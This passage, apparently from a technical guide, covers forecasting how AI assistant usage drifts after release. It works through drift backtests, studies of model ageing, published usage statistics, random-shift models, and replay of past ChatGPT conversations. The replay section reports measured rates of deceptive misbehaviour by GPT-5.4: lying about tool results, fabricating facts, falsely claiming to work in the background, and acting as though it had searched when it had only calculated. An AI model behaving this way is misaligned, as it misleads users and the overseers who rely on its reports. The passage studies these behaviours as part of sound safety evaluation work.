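The shifts don't grow in proportion to the lead time. Health questions rise every winter and then fall back, which adds to many of the half-year shifts but largely cancels out over a full year.

Eight past shifts are too few to set a 95% limit. If the next shift is equally likely to take any rank among the nine, it has a 1 in 9 (11%) chance of exceeding the largest of the first eight. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 past shifts, or almost five years of quarterly shifts. The one-year figures are even weaker because the five windows overlap. Two years of data contain only two separate one-year shifts, and a third would have a 1 in 3 chance of exceeding both.

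For the backtest, suppose the developer uses a seasonal method, forecasting each quarter by adding the change from the same quarter a year earlier to the current profile. This needs a year of history, which leaves only four quarters to test. The seasonal method misses by 1, 2, 3 and 2 points, an average of 2.0. The naive forecast misses by 2, 3, 5 and 1, an average of 2.75. The seasonal method looks better, but four tests are too few to be confident. Its largest miss is in the launch quarter, when it predicts no account actions. The section on checking the forecast covers scoring rules for forecasts that give probabilities.

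The claim in the first example, a failure rate below 2%, had a breakdown value of about 3.3 points. The median shift over one quarter is smaller than that, but the largest is bigger, and the median shift over a year is much bigger. Using total variation alone, the developer can't support the claim for a year.

However, most of the movement in this series went from writing to general questions, which fail equally often. To test the effect of larger shifts in failure-prone классes, the developer can apply each of the five one-year changes to the current profile, holding the failure rate in each class fixed. The highest overall failure rate this produces is 1.88%, so the claim would still hold if any of these changes happened again. The claim then depends on the share of account actions rising by no more than about 2 percentage points in a year, and the record contains only one launch by which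 to judge that.

The limited preview in the second example is in a worse position because its guarantee fails once account actions exceed about 1% of use. The one relevant observation in the series is that account actions reached 2% in the quarter they launched.

### What studies of ageing models measured

The often-repeated claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), who applied a cut-off procedure like the one above to prediction errors. They picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from some time later. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training. After 20,000 trials, they plotted the median and quartiles of this ratio against the model's age.

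The 91% is the share of 128 model-dataset pairs that showed degradation, and it doesn't measure the size of the loss. The pairs came from four standard types of model and 32 datasets. Fifteen of the datasets recorded flight delays at US airports, eleven recorded the prices of individual stocks, and the other six covered hospital waiting times and the weather in Basel. The researchers used only datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at the start. The 91% therefore can't be used as the probability that a chatbot will get worse.

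The study is more useful for its design and two of its observations. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate. The same drift can therefore degrade one model but not another, so a forecast of shift has to be combined with tests of the particular model. In other pairs of dataset and model, the typical error stayed moderate while the gap between good and bad outcomes widened, which is a reason to forecast a high quantile as well as a median.

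Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of five datasets: school yearbook photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research paper titles. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. They report an average performance drop of 20% in their abstract, but their results for ordinary training show an average drop of 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the starting score.

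Neither number is a base rate, because a dataset had to show a substantial and gradual drop in performance to be included. Yao and colleagues rejected a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to their targets because its drop was sudden, and one on rainfall because it had almost no drop. On the rainfall data, a model trained only on earlier months was 46.1% accurate, and one trained on a mixture of earlier and later months was 47.6% accurate. To estimate how often drift does damage, a developer would also need to count datasets like the rainfall one.

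The time spans are also much longer than those of a software release. The yearbook models were trained on photographs from before 1970 and tested on photographs from as late as 2013. Accuracy didn't fall steadily over that period, and was higher on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. The benchmark's second test is closer to what a developer needs, because it trains a model at each date in turn and measures the average and worst performance over the next few periods.

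Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that part of a drop in accuracy over time can come from later data being harder, rather than from the model's age. In the yearbook photographs, the visual differences between male and female portraits became less clear over the decades. They correct for this by dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the later period. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 80%, and a newly trained one reaches 84% on the later data. Then 6 of the 10 points come from harder data, and retraining would recover the other 4.

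Iovine and colleagues tested their measures on only two of the five *Wild-Time* datasets. On the satellite images, a model updated until a given year retained at least 60% of the newly trained model's accuracy for an average of 5.1 years. That threshold is lenient, and some models may have stayed above it for longer, since the observation window ended at six years. A conditional guarantee has to account for the whole drop in accuracy, whatever its cause, but separating the causes matters when the developer plans to rely on retraining to keep the failure rate down.

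### How fast the use of AI products changes

Few of these datasets resemble requests to an assistant, but AI companies now publish records of how people use their products. The table converts some of the published changes into quarterly rates.

| Measure | Period | Change | Points per quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT: writing | About a year to mid-2025 | 36% to 24% | −3 |
| ChatGPT: use outside work | June 2024 to July 2025 | About 50% to 73% | +5 |
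| Claude.ai: computing tasks | March to November 2025 | 40% to 34% | −2 |
| Claude.ai: directive conversations | January to August 2025 | 27% to 39% | +5 |
| Claude.ai: directive conversations | August to November 2025 | 39% to 32% | −7 |
| Claude.ai: coursework | November 2025 to February 2026 | 19% to 12% | −7 |
| Codex: individual users who invoke skills | March to June 2026 | 5% to about a quarter | About +18 |

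The ChatGPT figures come from two summaries of an OpenAI study, UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* and *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The first three Claude.ai rows come from the January edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), a series of reports on how people use its models, and the coursework figures come from the March edition (Anthropic, 2026). In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a skill is a packaged workflow that users can run again. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports the growth in skills from OpenAI's data.

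The total variation between two profiles is at least as large as the change in any one share. Five of the seven rows therefore moved faster than 3.3 points a quarter, the breakdown value in the first example. The skills row counts users instead of requests, but its rise of about fivefold in a little over three months shows how quickly a new way of using an agent can spread. A similar rise in the assistant's account actions would reach the second guarantee's breakdown value.

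These rates probably overstate ordinary drift, because reports tend to feature changes their writers found notable. The *Wild-Time* average has the same weakness, so a complete series is preferable. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is one such series, covering personal ChatGPT accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. Anyone may use the data with attribution (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026). The 27 months give 26 one-month shifts, enough for a 95% limit at that lead time if the shifts are roughly independent, but only two non-overlapping one-year shifts. OpenAI (2026) relies on automated classifiers and adds random noise to protect privacy, so the series is unsuitable for measuring very small shifts.

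The measured shift depends heavily on the choice of classes. The split of ChatGPT use between work and other purposes shifted by about 23 points in roughly a year. When use is sorted by topic instead, the fall in writing implies a shift of at least 12 points over a similar period. A developer therefore can't apply a published rate of drift to its own product unless it sorts use into similar classes.

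Different editions of a report can be hard to compare. The March edition of Anthropic's report states that computing tasks on Claude.ai had decreased by 18% since August 2025. Yet their share was 35% in February, and Anthropic's September 2025 report had put coding at 36%. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, a developer can avoid the problem by running a single classifier over the whole record.

Drift can also come from users moving between products. Anthropic attributes part of the change on Claude.ai to coding work moving to its API, where the coding agent Claude Code runs. A record of the chat service alone would show coding declining while the company's models were doing more of it.

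Usage also varies with the day and the season. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each drew on a single seven-day sample, which includes both weekdays and a weekend but misses changes over the academic year. Anthropic attributes part of the winter fall in coursework to student holidays. Misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT also vary from week to week, as the section on replay describes. A forecast for a full year should therefore include the busiest week for each risky class, because an annual average can hide a short period in which the guarantee fails.

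### When extrapolation works

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, says a forecaster can assume the next period will resemble the present, estimate its conditions from new inputs as they arrive, or predict the change. Before release there are no new inputs, so the forecaster must either assume conditions will stay the same or predict how they will change. Prediction is most likely to work when drift is incremental or when earlier conditions return on a known schedule. It does badly when one set of conditions suddenly replaces another.

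The share of Claude.ai conversations that were directive provides a small backtest. It rose by 12 points in the seven months to August 2025. Extending that trend would have predicted 44% for November, 12 points above the actual figure of 32%. A forecast of no change since August would have missed by 7 points. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is towards more automation and that the August figure exaggerated its speed. It also suggests that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have made use more collaborative.

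Anthropic's forecast for US states had a similar problem. Between August and November 2025, states with low usage per person caught up quickly, and the company calculated that usage would even out across the country in 2 to 5 years if the pace continued. It warned that the estimate came from a single three-month change. With three more months of data, the estimate rose to 5 to 9 years.

Extrapolation has worked in other cases. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use on personal accounts kept following past trends during the first quarter. That balance depends on the habits of a very large number of people, so a single product change is unlikely to reverse it quickly.

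Drift caused by users gaining experience may be fairly predictable, since a developer knows how old its accounts are. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages per day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. On Claude.ai, personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among those who had joined a year earlier. A developer could forecast how many accounts of each age it will have and combine their usage profiles. This forecast could be wrong because people who joined a year ago may differ from people who join now, and the older group includes only those who stayed.

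Researchers have also built methods that predict a whole distribution. *DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) weighted past examples so that together they would resemble the next period's data. For stock prices, the method reweighted the previous two years of data each month. It learned from 2011 to 2015 data which weights would have matched the following month, and the researchers then tested it on 2016 to 2020. Models trained on the reweighted data predicted stock trends, electricity demand and solar radiation better.

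Those three tasks have daily or yearly cycles, and according to the paper, the method may not handle drift that is always sudden and follows no pattern. Reweighting the assistant's records from before the launch also could not have given account actions a share above zero, because those records contained none.

New features are a common reason for such jumps. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. OpenAI's staff knew the release date, but nobody could have predicted it from earlier image requests. A developer should therefore forecast the effect of planned launches separately, estimating background drift from quarters without a launch and the jump from earlier launches. In the invented series, the launch quarter had a shift of 5 points, while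 the largest shift in any other quarter was 3.

Nobody can predict when an epidemic or a competitor's collapse will disrupt use, and a short record without such events is weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose that no outside event disrupted use in any of the eight quarterly intervals, and that each quarter has the same independent chance of one. By the same reasoning as for a clean test record, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that this chance is below 31% per quarter.

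## Estimating plausible shift when there is no record of drift

A developer releasing its first assistant has no record of how usage changed in the past. It can still measure how much requests in its test data differ from one another, or how much results differ between pilot customers or other sites already using the system. The developer can use either measurement to estimate how much shift to assume, provided that future conditions differ from present ones by about as much.

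### Variation within the present data

Cauchois and colleagues propose two algorithms for estimating ρ, the radius of the f-divergence ball that a guarantee should cover. Both look for a part of the existing data where the model does badly, then choose a ρ large enough for the guarantee to hold there. They apply to prediction sets, which contain every answer that scores below a threshold.

The inputs must be numbers, so a developer would convert text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers. For example, requests might become steadily more medical along one direction.

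The first algorithm tries many directions:

1. Draw directions at random. In a simulation, Cauchois and colleagues drew 5,000.
2. Choose δ, the smallest share of the data that counts as a subgroup. The simulation used one third.
3. Line up the examples along each direction and find the unbroken stretch, containing at least δ of the data, where the lists most often miss the right answer.
4. Raise the threshold until even the worst stretch has the required coverage, such as 95%, in nearly all directions. The simulation required this in 95% of them.
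5. Find the share b of the whole dataset that the raised threshold covers. The estimate of ρ is the radius at which worst-case coverage falls from b to 95%.

For the chi-square divergence, step 5 is the worst-case coverage formula solved for ρ:

ρ = (b − 0.95)² / (2b(1 − b)).

If protecting the worst stretches takes a threshold that covers 98% of all the data, ρ is 0.023.

The second algorithm replaces the random directions with one found by regression. It splits the data in half and uses one half to predict each example's score from its inputs, which gives the direction in which the model's errors grow. It then finds the worst stretch along that direction in the other half, and sets the threshold and ρ as before. Without the split, the same chance errors could both determine the direction and make it look bad. This algorithm is faster, but Cauchois and colleagues prove that it finds the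 worst direction only under strong assumptions, including that the same direction is worst at every threshold.

They tested both algorithms on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets described earlier. They trained an image classifier on 70% of the original data, used the other 30% to set the thresholds, and measured coverage on the new images. Standard conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust lists covered more in both cases and were not much longer. Choosing the direction by random sampling, regression or a classifier that separated high scores from low ones made little difference. That is encouraging, because the method for rebuilding the test sets was unrelated to directions in the input space.

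The same formula gives a rough idea of how large these shifts were. A fall in coverage from 95% to 88% requires a chi-square divergence of at least 0.052, and a fall from 90% to 80% requires at least 0.056. An assumed shift of 0.01 would therefore have been too small for either test set.

Cauchois and colleagues also ran the robust method on the nine reweighted datasets, and average coverage was above 95% on five of them. That experiment provides little evidence about how to estimate ρ, because they fixed it at 0.01 after measuring the divergences of the shifts they were going to apply.

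### When present subgroups are a poor guide

The algorithms assume that future data could differ from present data as much as present subgroups do. Cauchois and colleagues motivate this assumption with a population of several distinct groups. If the guarantee holds in every group, it also holds for any future mixture of them.

The result depends heavily on δ, which the developer still has to choose. The assistant in the first example is finished and has no threshold to raise, but the developer can find its worst subgroup of each size and calculate the ρ at which the overall failure rate could rise that far. This calculation uses the five classes instead of directions and starts from the measured failure rate of 1.7%.

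| Smallest subgroup that counts (δ) | Worst subgroup | Its failure rate | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of requests | Coding, health and account actions | 3.3% | 0.008 |
| 10% | Health and account actions | 6% | 0.055 |
| 2% | Account actions | 10% | 0.21 |

The claim that the failure rate is below 2% holds only if δ is above 70%. Setting δ = 30% guards against a future in which all requests come from the three riskiest classes, whereas repeating the worst one-year change in the invented drift record gave a failure rate of only 1.88%. So the subgroup method can be far too cautious when the mix of requests changes.

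It can also be far too optimistic. The algorithms select subgroups by their inputs and leave the right answers unchanged, so they can't show how far those answers might change. The resulting ball covers some conditional shifts, but only up to a size estimated from differences between inputs.

A narrow test set causes a similar error. If the developer's staff write all the health questions from one template, the subgroups will resemble each other and ρ will be small. A more varied test set would give a larger, more realistic ρ, so a developer who puts less work into the test set gets a more reassuring estimate. The developer should check where the test requests came from before using the estimate.

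Estimates from small subgroups have more sampling error. Only 6 of the 3,000 tests in the limited preview covered account actions, and a search through thousands of small subsets will find some that look bad by chance. Setting δ higher reduces this problem but hides rare classes.

### Variation between sites

Comparing sites can show how both inputs and outcomes change. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used two projects in which research sites repeated the same social-science experiments. The data include 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Each pair of sites provides a small forecasting test, in which the result at the second site is predicted from the result at the first and the characteristics of the second site's participants.

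The usual approach assumes a covariate shift. For example, if the second site has older participants, the analyst gives older participants at the first site more weight. Jin and colleagues found that prediction intervals that allowed only for sampling error and covariate shift contained the true result less often than they should have. People with the same recorded characteristics responded differently at different sites, so there was also a conditional shift.

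However, the size of the covariate shift often gave an upper limit on the size of the conditional shift. This helps forecasting because a developer can sometimes learn who the new users are before seeing how the system performs for them.

The pattern appeared only after Jin and colleagues standardised both measures. Raw differences are not comparable because they can be in different units, such as years of age and points on a questionnaire. They divided the covariate shift by how much the covariates vary among people at the first site. For the conditional shift, they divided the difference in results that remained after reweighting by the variation in outcomes that the covariates don't explain. Both measures are then in standard deviations. If average age differs by 2 years and ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the covariate shift is 0.2. If the results still differ by 3 points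 after reweighting, and the unexplained part of the outcome has a standard deviation of 20 points, the conditional shift is 0.15.

### The random-shift model

Nothing in the definition of a covariate shift implies that it should limit a conditional shift. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a random-shift model, in which many small, unrelated causes disturb every part of the data. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, describe it as follows:

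1. Divide all possible cases, meaning inputs together with their outcomes, into m regions that are equally likely under the original conditions.
2. Multiply the probability of each region by a random weight W. The weights are positive and independent of each other.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Take the weights to average 1. For any quantity f, such as a user's age or whether a request fails, the average of f then changes by a random amount that is roughly normal, with variance

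(Var(W) / m) × Var(f).

The first factor is the same for every quantity. Its square root, the strength of the shift, is the typical change in any quantity's average, measured in that quantity's standard deviations. Covariates and the unexplained part of the outcome should therefore move by similar standardised amounts, so an analyst who measures how far the covariates move can estimate how far the outcome is likely to move.

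*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) states the central condition that events with equal probability are disturbed to a similar degree. If health questions and late-night requests each make up 8% of use, their shares should be similarly unstable. The condition fails if an opponent changes only the cases where the system is weak.

The model also explains why a worst-case limit is so much wider. The chi-square divergence between the old and new conditions is about half the variance of the weights, Var(W). The worst shift of that size puts all the extra probability where it does the most harm, and moves an average by √Var(W) standard deviations. Random weights mostly cancel out, so the typical movement is smaller by a factor of √m, where m is the number of regions. At a divergence of ρ = 0.01, the worst case would raise the assistant's failure rate by 1.8 points, from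 1.7% to about 3.5%, while the typical random change with 100 regions would be 0.18 points.

Jin and colleagues used the pattern to build prediction intervals. They started from the reweighted estimate and added an allowance for conditional shift, scaled to the measured covariate shift. These intervals had reliable coverage and were narrower than those from worst-case bounds. When they had no data from other studies to set the size of the worst-case bounds, they used outcomes from the target site. A developer making a forecast would not have those outcomes and would have to guess the size.

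### Applying the model to the assistant

Suppose a pilot company uses the assistant with the profile in the first example. A second, similar company is about to join and sends the developer its request counts per class from an older tool. These counts give a profile of 38% writing, 33% general questions, 19% coding, 8% health questions and 2% account actions. The total variation distance between the two companies' profiles is 3 points.

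The developer doesn't need the individual requests. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, estimate the strength of a random shift from group counts and averages, after subtracting the differences that sampling error alone would produce. If each company has supplied hundreds of thousands of requests, sampling error is small enough to leave out:

1. Reweight the class failure rates to the new profile. The expected failure rate is 1.69%.
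2. For each class, square the change in its share and divide by its old share. The results add up to 0.0045.
3. Divide by 4, because only four of the five shares can vary independently, and take the square root. The strength of the shift is about 0.034.
4. Multiply by the standard deviation of failures within classes, which is 12.8 percentage points. The typical conditional shift in the failure rate is about 0.43 points.
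5. Widen this to a 95% range. Four shares give only a rough estimate of strength, so the multiplier is about 2.8 instead of the usual 2. The allowance is 1.2 points in each direction.

The forecast failure rate is between 0.5% and 2.9%. The claim that it is below 2% would still hold if only the mix changed, but the allowance for changes within classes is far larger than the effect of the mix, so the claim no longer has enough support.

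More summary figures, such as average request lengths and shares by language and job, would narrow the range. With four independent figures, the true strength could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, while with forty the range would be about 0.8 to 1.3 times.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler also derive how much the average outcome within a class should change. The typical change is proportional to the strength of the shift and to the variation in outcomes within the class, and inversely proportional to the square root of the class's share. In this example, the failure rate for writing would typically change by about 0.5 percentage points. The rate for account actions, which are rare and fail unpredictably, would typically change by about 7 percentage points from its starting value of 10%. The ratio-of-shares guarantee assumes that failure rates within classes stay fixed. Under this model,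 that assumption is least safe for the rare, risky classes that determine the bound.

### Tests outside social science

Several later studies have checked whether other data fit the random-shift model. To do this, Zhang and Rothenhäusler combine the inputs and outcomes into many uncorrelated quantities, calculate how far each one's average differs between two populations, and plot the sorted differences against what a bell curve would produce. If the two populations are the same, the points fall on a reference line. A random shift gives a straight but steeper line, because every difference grows by a similar factor. A bend means some quantities moved much more than the model predicts.

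For sales records covering 50 items in 10 stores from 2013 to 2017, the plots comparing the first store with the others were roughly straight and steeper than the reference line, as the model predicts. US health survey data on lead in people's blood fitted the model less well. The plot for 2001 and 2005 showed little shift of any kind, but the plots comparing 1999 with 2015 and 2017 had a clear S-shaped bend. Data on hospital payments by Medicare, the US public health insurer, partly fitted the model when the researchers compared California with other states, but the largest differences departed from the line.

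The evidence from genetic data is also mixed. Jeong and Rothenhäusler compared gene activity across 44 human tissues, using 1,000 random pairs of genes. Their model for several related populations predicts that if two tissues differ from a third in similar ways, their measurements will fall along a line. A straight line explained 71% of the variation in one comparison and 2% in another.

The model can improve predictions even where it fits imperfectly. Zhang and Rothenhäusler used group averages from the later year to adjust a predictor of blood lead by an amount that depended on the estimated strength of the shift. Across 15 comparisons between years at least a decade apart, the average squared error fell from 0.107 to 0.074 when the averages came from 800 people. An adjustment that assumed no shift reduced it only to 0.083. On the Medicare data, a version of the method for neural networks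 improved predictions for six of seven Midwestern states, reducing the error by 26% to 39% in three of them.

Changes over time need more care than differences between places. In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) apply the model to yearbook photographs, stock volatility and New York taxi rides, and their method improved predictions on all three. But they treat changes as random only after accounting for trends, seasons and known breaks, and they call the independence of the weights a strong assumption. The bends in the blood-lead plots are consistent with the need to account for trends separately, since a steady trend over 16 or 18 years would not look like many small random changes.

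These studies test the model or predictions based on it, but they don't repeat Jin and colleagues' comparison of covariate and conditional shift across hundreds of studies, and none uses requests to an AI assistant. Applying the pattern to a chatbot is therefore an analogy with moderate support. A developer with ten pilot customers could test the pattern directly by treating each customer in turn as new, predicting its failure rate from the other nine, and comparing the standardised error with the standardised covariate shift. If an eleventh customer is like the first ten, its ratio of conditional to covariate shift has about a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all of theirs.

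### Launching to new users

Jin and colleagues limit their finding to natural differences between sites, as opposed to differences designed to make the prediction fail. They say the pattern can break down when, for example, a site changes how it recruits participants. The sites in their data followed a common protocol and differed mostly by accident.

Companies often deliberately change how they recruit customers when they launch a product. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US online retailer that used a model to identify customers who were likely to leave. A few months later, the company found that the model did substantially worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign. The campaign had shifted the mix of customers in a particular direction instead of changing every characteristic a little.

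For the assistant, the random-shift estimate is most credible when new users arrive in much the same way as the old ones, such as when the developer admits the next group from a waiting list or adds a company in the same industry. It is much less credible when the developer moves from invited testers to the general public, because testers volunteered and may be more patient or more skilled. An advertising campaign aimed at nurses could change health questions far more than other requests. If the developer averaged that change with the small changes in writing and coding requests, the estimated strength of the shift would be too low for health questions.

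The model's central condition does not hold for people who try to make the assistant misbehave. They search for requests on which the assistant fails, so its failure rate can rise a great deal while the usage profile hardly changes. A worst-case limit is more appropriate for these users.

When the developer knows what is changing, it can treat that change, here the campaign, as a named shift. It would estimate how many nurses will join and what they will ask, then add a random-shift allowance for everything those estimates leave out. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, study a model with a similar division. It allows the inputs to change in any way, while many small random shocks alter the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The developer has to estimate the strength of those shocks from something other than the new input mix,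 such as earlier differences in failure rates between pilot customers with similar requests.

Neither subgroups nor sites help with a type of request that nobody has made before. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual measure of conditional shift is not well defined when the old and new inputs don't overlap, because there are no old outcomes to compare with the new ones.

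## Replaying past conversations through the new model

A developer that already has a model in use can test its successor on the requests users sent to the old one. Records of past drift show how requests change, but not how a new model will handle them. Replay measures this directly, on the assumption that users will keep sending much the same requests. OpenAI tested the method on a large scale in a study by Williams and colleagues, who call it deployment simulation.

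### How the method works

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
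4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the grading instructions for each one. A grader, which is another model following those instructions, labels every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The rate measured in the replay becomes the forecast without adjustment. When OpenAI replayed conversations through GPT-5.4, the model falsely claimed to be working in the background in 12 of every 100,000 replies, so that was the forecast. The rate after release was 8 per 100,000.

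The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and any earlier replies still come from the old model. In deployment, the new model would have written those too, and users might have responded differently. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the reasoning versions of four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the team could forecast three releases, each from its predecessor's conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about what a tool had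 returned. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes and reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier releases.

The study compared replay with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts covered nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second was the naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

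Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories where it can be compared with the difficult prompts, a rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay was right in 84% of such cases.

The gap between 92% and 54% somewhat overstates the advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test couldn't indicate a direction. Without those cases, the scores are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10.

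A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by at least 1.5-fold. Where the change was smaller, the forecast direction was right in 8 of 14 cases with replay and 9 with the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. The size of the forecast change is a more practical guide because the developer can see it in advance. By the paper's rounded figures, replay forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases, and the direction was right in 10 of them.

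Replay did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it beat the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, replay beat the naive forecast in 8 of 11 categories, compared with only 3 of the other 9. The table gives some of the best and worst results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | Naive forecast | Rate after release |
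| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 23 | 45 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Harassment | 37 | 56 | 63 |
| Fabricating facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21. The naive forecast was off by a factor of about 5 at most in any category.

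OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the naive forecast, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

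The developer can reduce the error by replaying the old model on its own conversations as well. If the simulation makes some behaviour look too rare, it should do so for both models, and the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's may still be right. The developer can then multiply the old model's real rate by that ratio. Across the 27 published forecasts for the nine categories, this correction reduces the median error from about 1.55-fold to 1.42-fold, which is slightly better than the naive forecast's 1.47-fold.

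Unlike a naive forecast, replay can also reveal misbehaviour that no existing test covers. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the audit after release. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

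### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A replay forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate these causes, the developer replays the new model again after release, on the conversations it has since had with users.

Suppose the assistant's developer replays a new version on requests with the usage profile from the first example. In live use, this version fails on 1% of writing requests, 1% of general questions, 1.5% of coding requests, 4% of health questions and 8% of account actions. In replay, only 4% of account actions fail, because the simulated accounts let some actions succeed that would fail on real accounts. After release, 3 percentage points of traffic move from writing to account actions.

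| Requests | Setting | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From before the release | Replay | 1.40% |
| From after the release | Replay | 1.49% |
| From after the release | Live use | 1.69% |

From the first row to the second, only the requests change, and the failure rate rises by a factor of 1.06. From the second row to the third, only the setting changes, and the rate rises by a factor of 1.13. The two factors multiply to give the total error, a factor of 1.21. Here both errors make the forecast too low, but they can also work in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

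Williams and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-5.4 and found that the simulation caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main fault was that the replayed replies came through different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this mismatch.

This is encouraging for replay, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. It is also one of the few direct measurements of the adverse effect of deployment shift between two releases of an AI product. The old conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the new ones from 12 to 26 March, a gap of between six and fifteen weeks.

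The 2.5-fold figure also puts a bound on the shift. Both replays used the same model and simulation. If the failure rate within each kind of conversation also stayed fixed, then, apart from chance, the ratio-of-shares bound described earlier implies that at least one kind's share of the traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 2.5. That kind may have been a tiny part of the traffic, so total variation between the two periods could still have been small.

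The figure of 2.5 may not be an upper limit, because both replays took place inside the imperfect simulation, which can hide some of the failures that a shift causes. In the assistant example, the move into account actions raised the actual failure rate by 0.21 points, but the replays show a rise of only 0.09 because account actions failed too rarely in the simulation. The same problem could affect calculator hacking, which the simulation hardly reproduced.

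The comparison also mixes two changes. The later conversations contained different user requests, and GPT-5.4 rather than GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in them. The figure comes from a single pair of releases, and a developer would want to measure it across many pairs.

A developer can collect more observations without waiting for the next release by replaying one model on conversations from each of several past months. Because the model stays the same, any change in the failure rate comes from the conversations and from chance. This backtests the assumption behind replay, and the developer can use the distribution of past errors to choose how large a shift to assume.

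### Recent or older conversations

Misbehaviour rates vary considerably while a single model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared this week-to-week variation with the change from each model to the next. In the typical category, rates varied more between weeks than between models, but in the categories whose rates changed most, the change of model made the bigger difference. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions and other settings during these periods.

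The developer should state which weeks a forecast covers and give a range at least as wide as the normal variation from week to week.

The variation also affects which conversations to replay. A long window covers more situations and more of the year, while a short, recent one is closer to the conditions at release. Williams and colleagues used long windows, including about three months for GPT-5, and concluded afterwards that recent conversations might have been better. But recent conversations can be unrepresentative when the season is about to change. The assistant gets more health questions in winter, for example, so a developer releasing in December should include conversations from the previous winter.

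For smaller companies, a short window may also contain too few conversations. A behaviour that occurs 5 times per 100,000 replies will appear about 10 times in a sample of 200,000, though the count could easily range from 4 to 17 by chance. A service as large as ChatGPT can draw a sample that large from one week, but a company with 20,000 conversations a week needs ten weeks of records.

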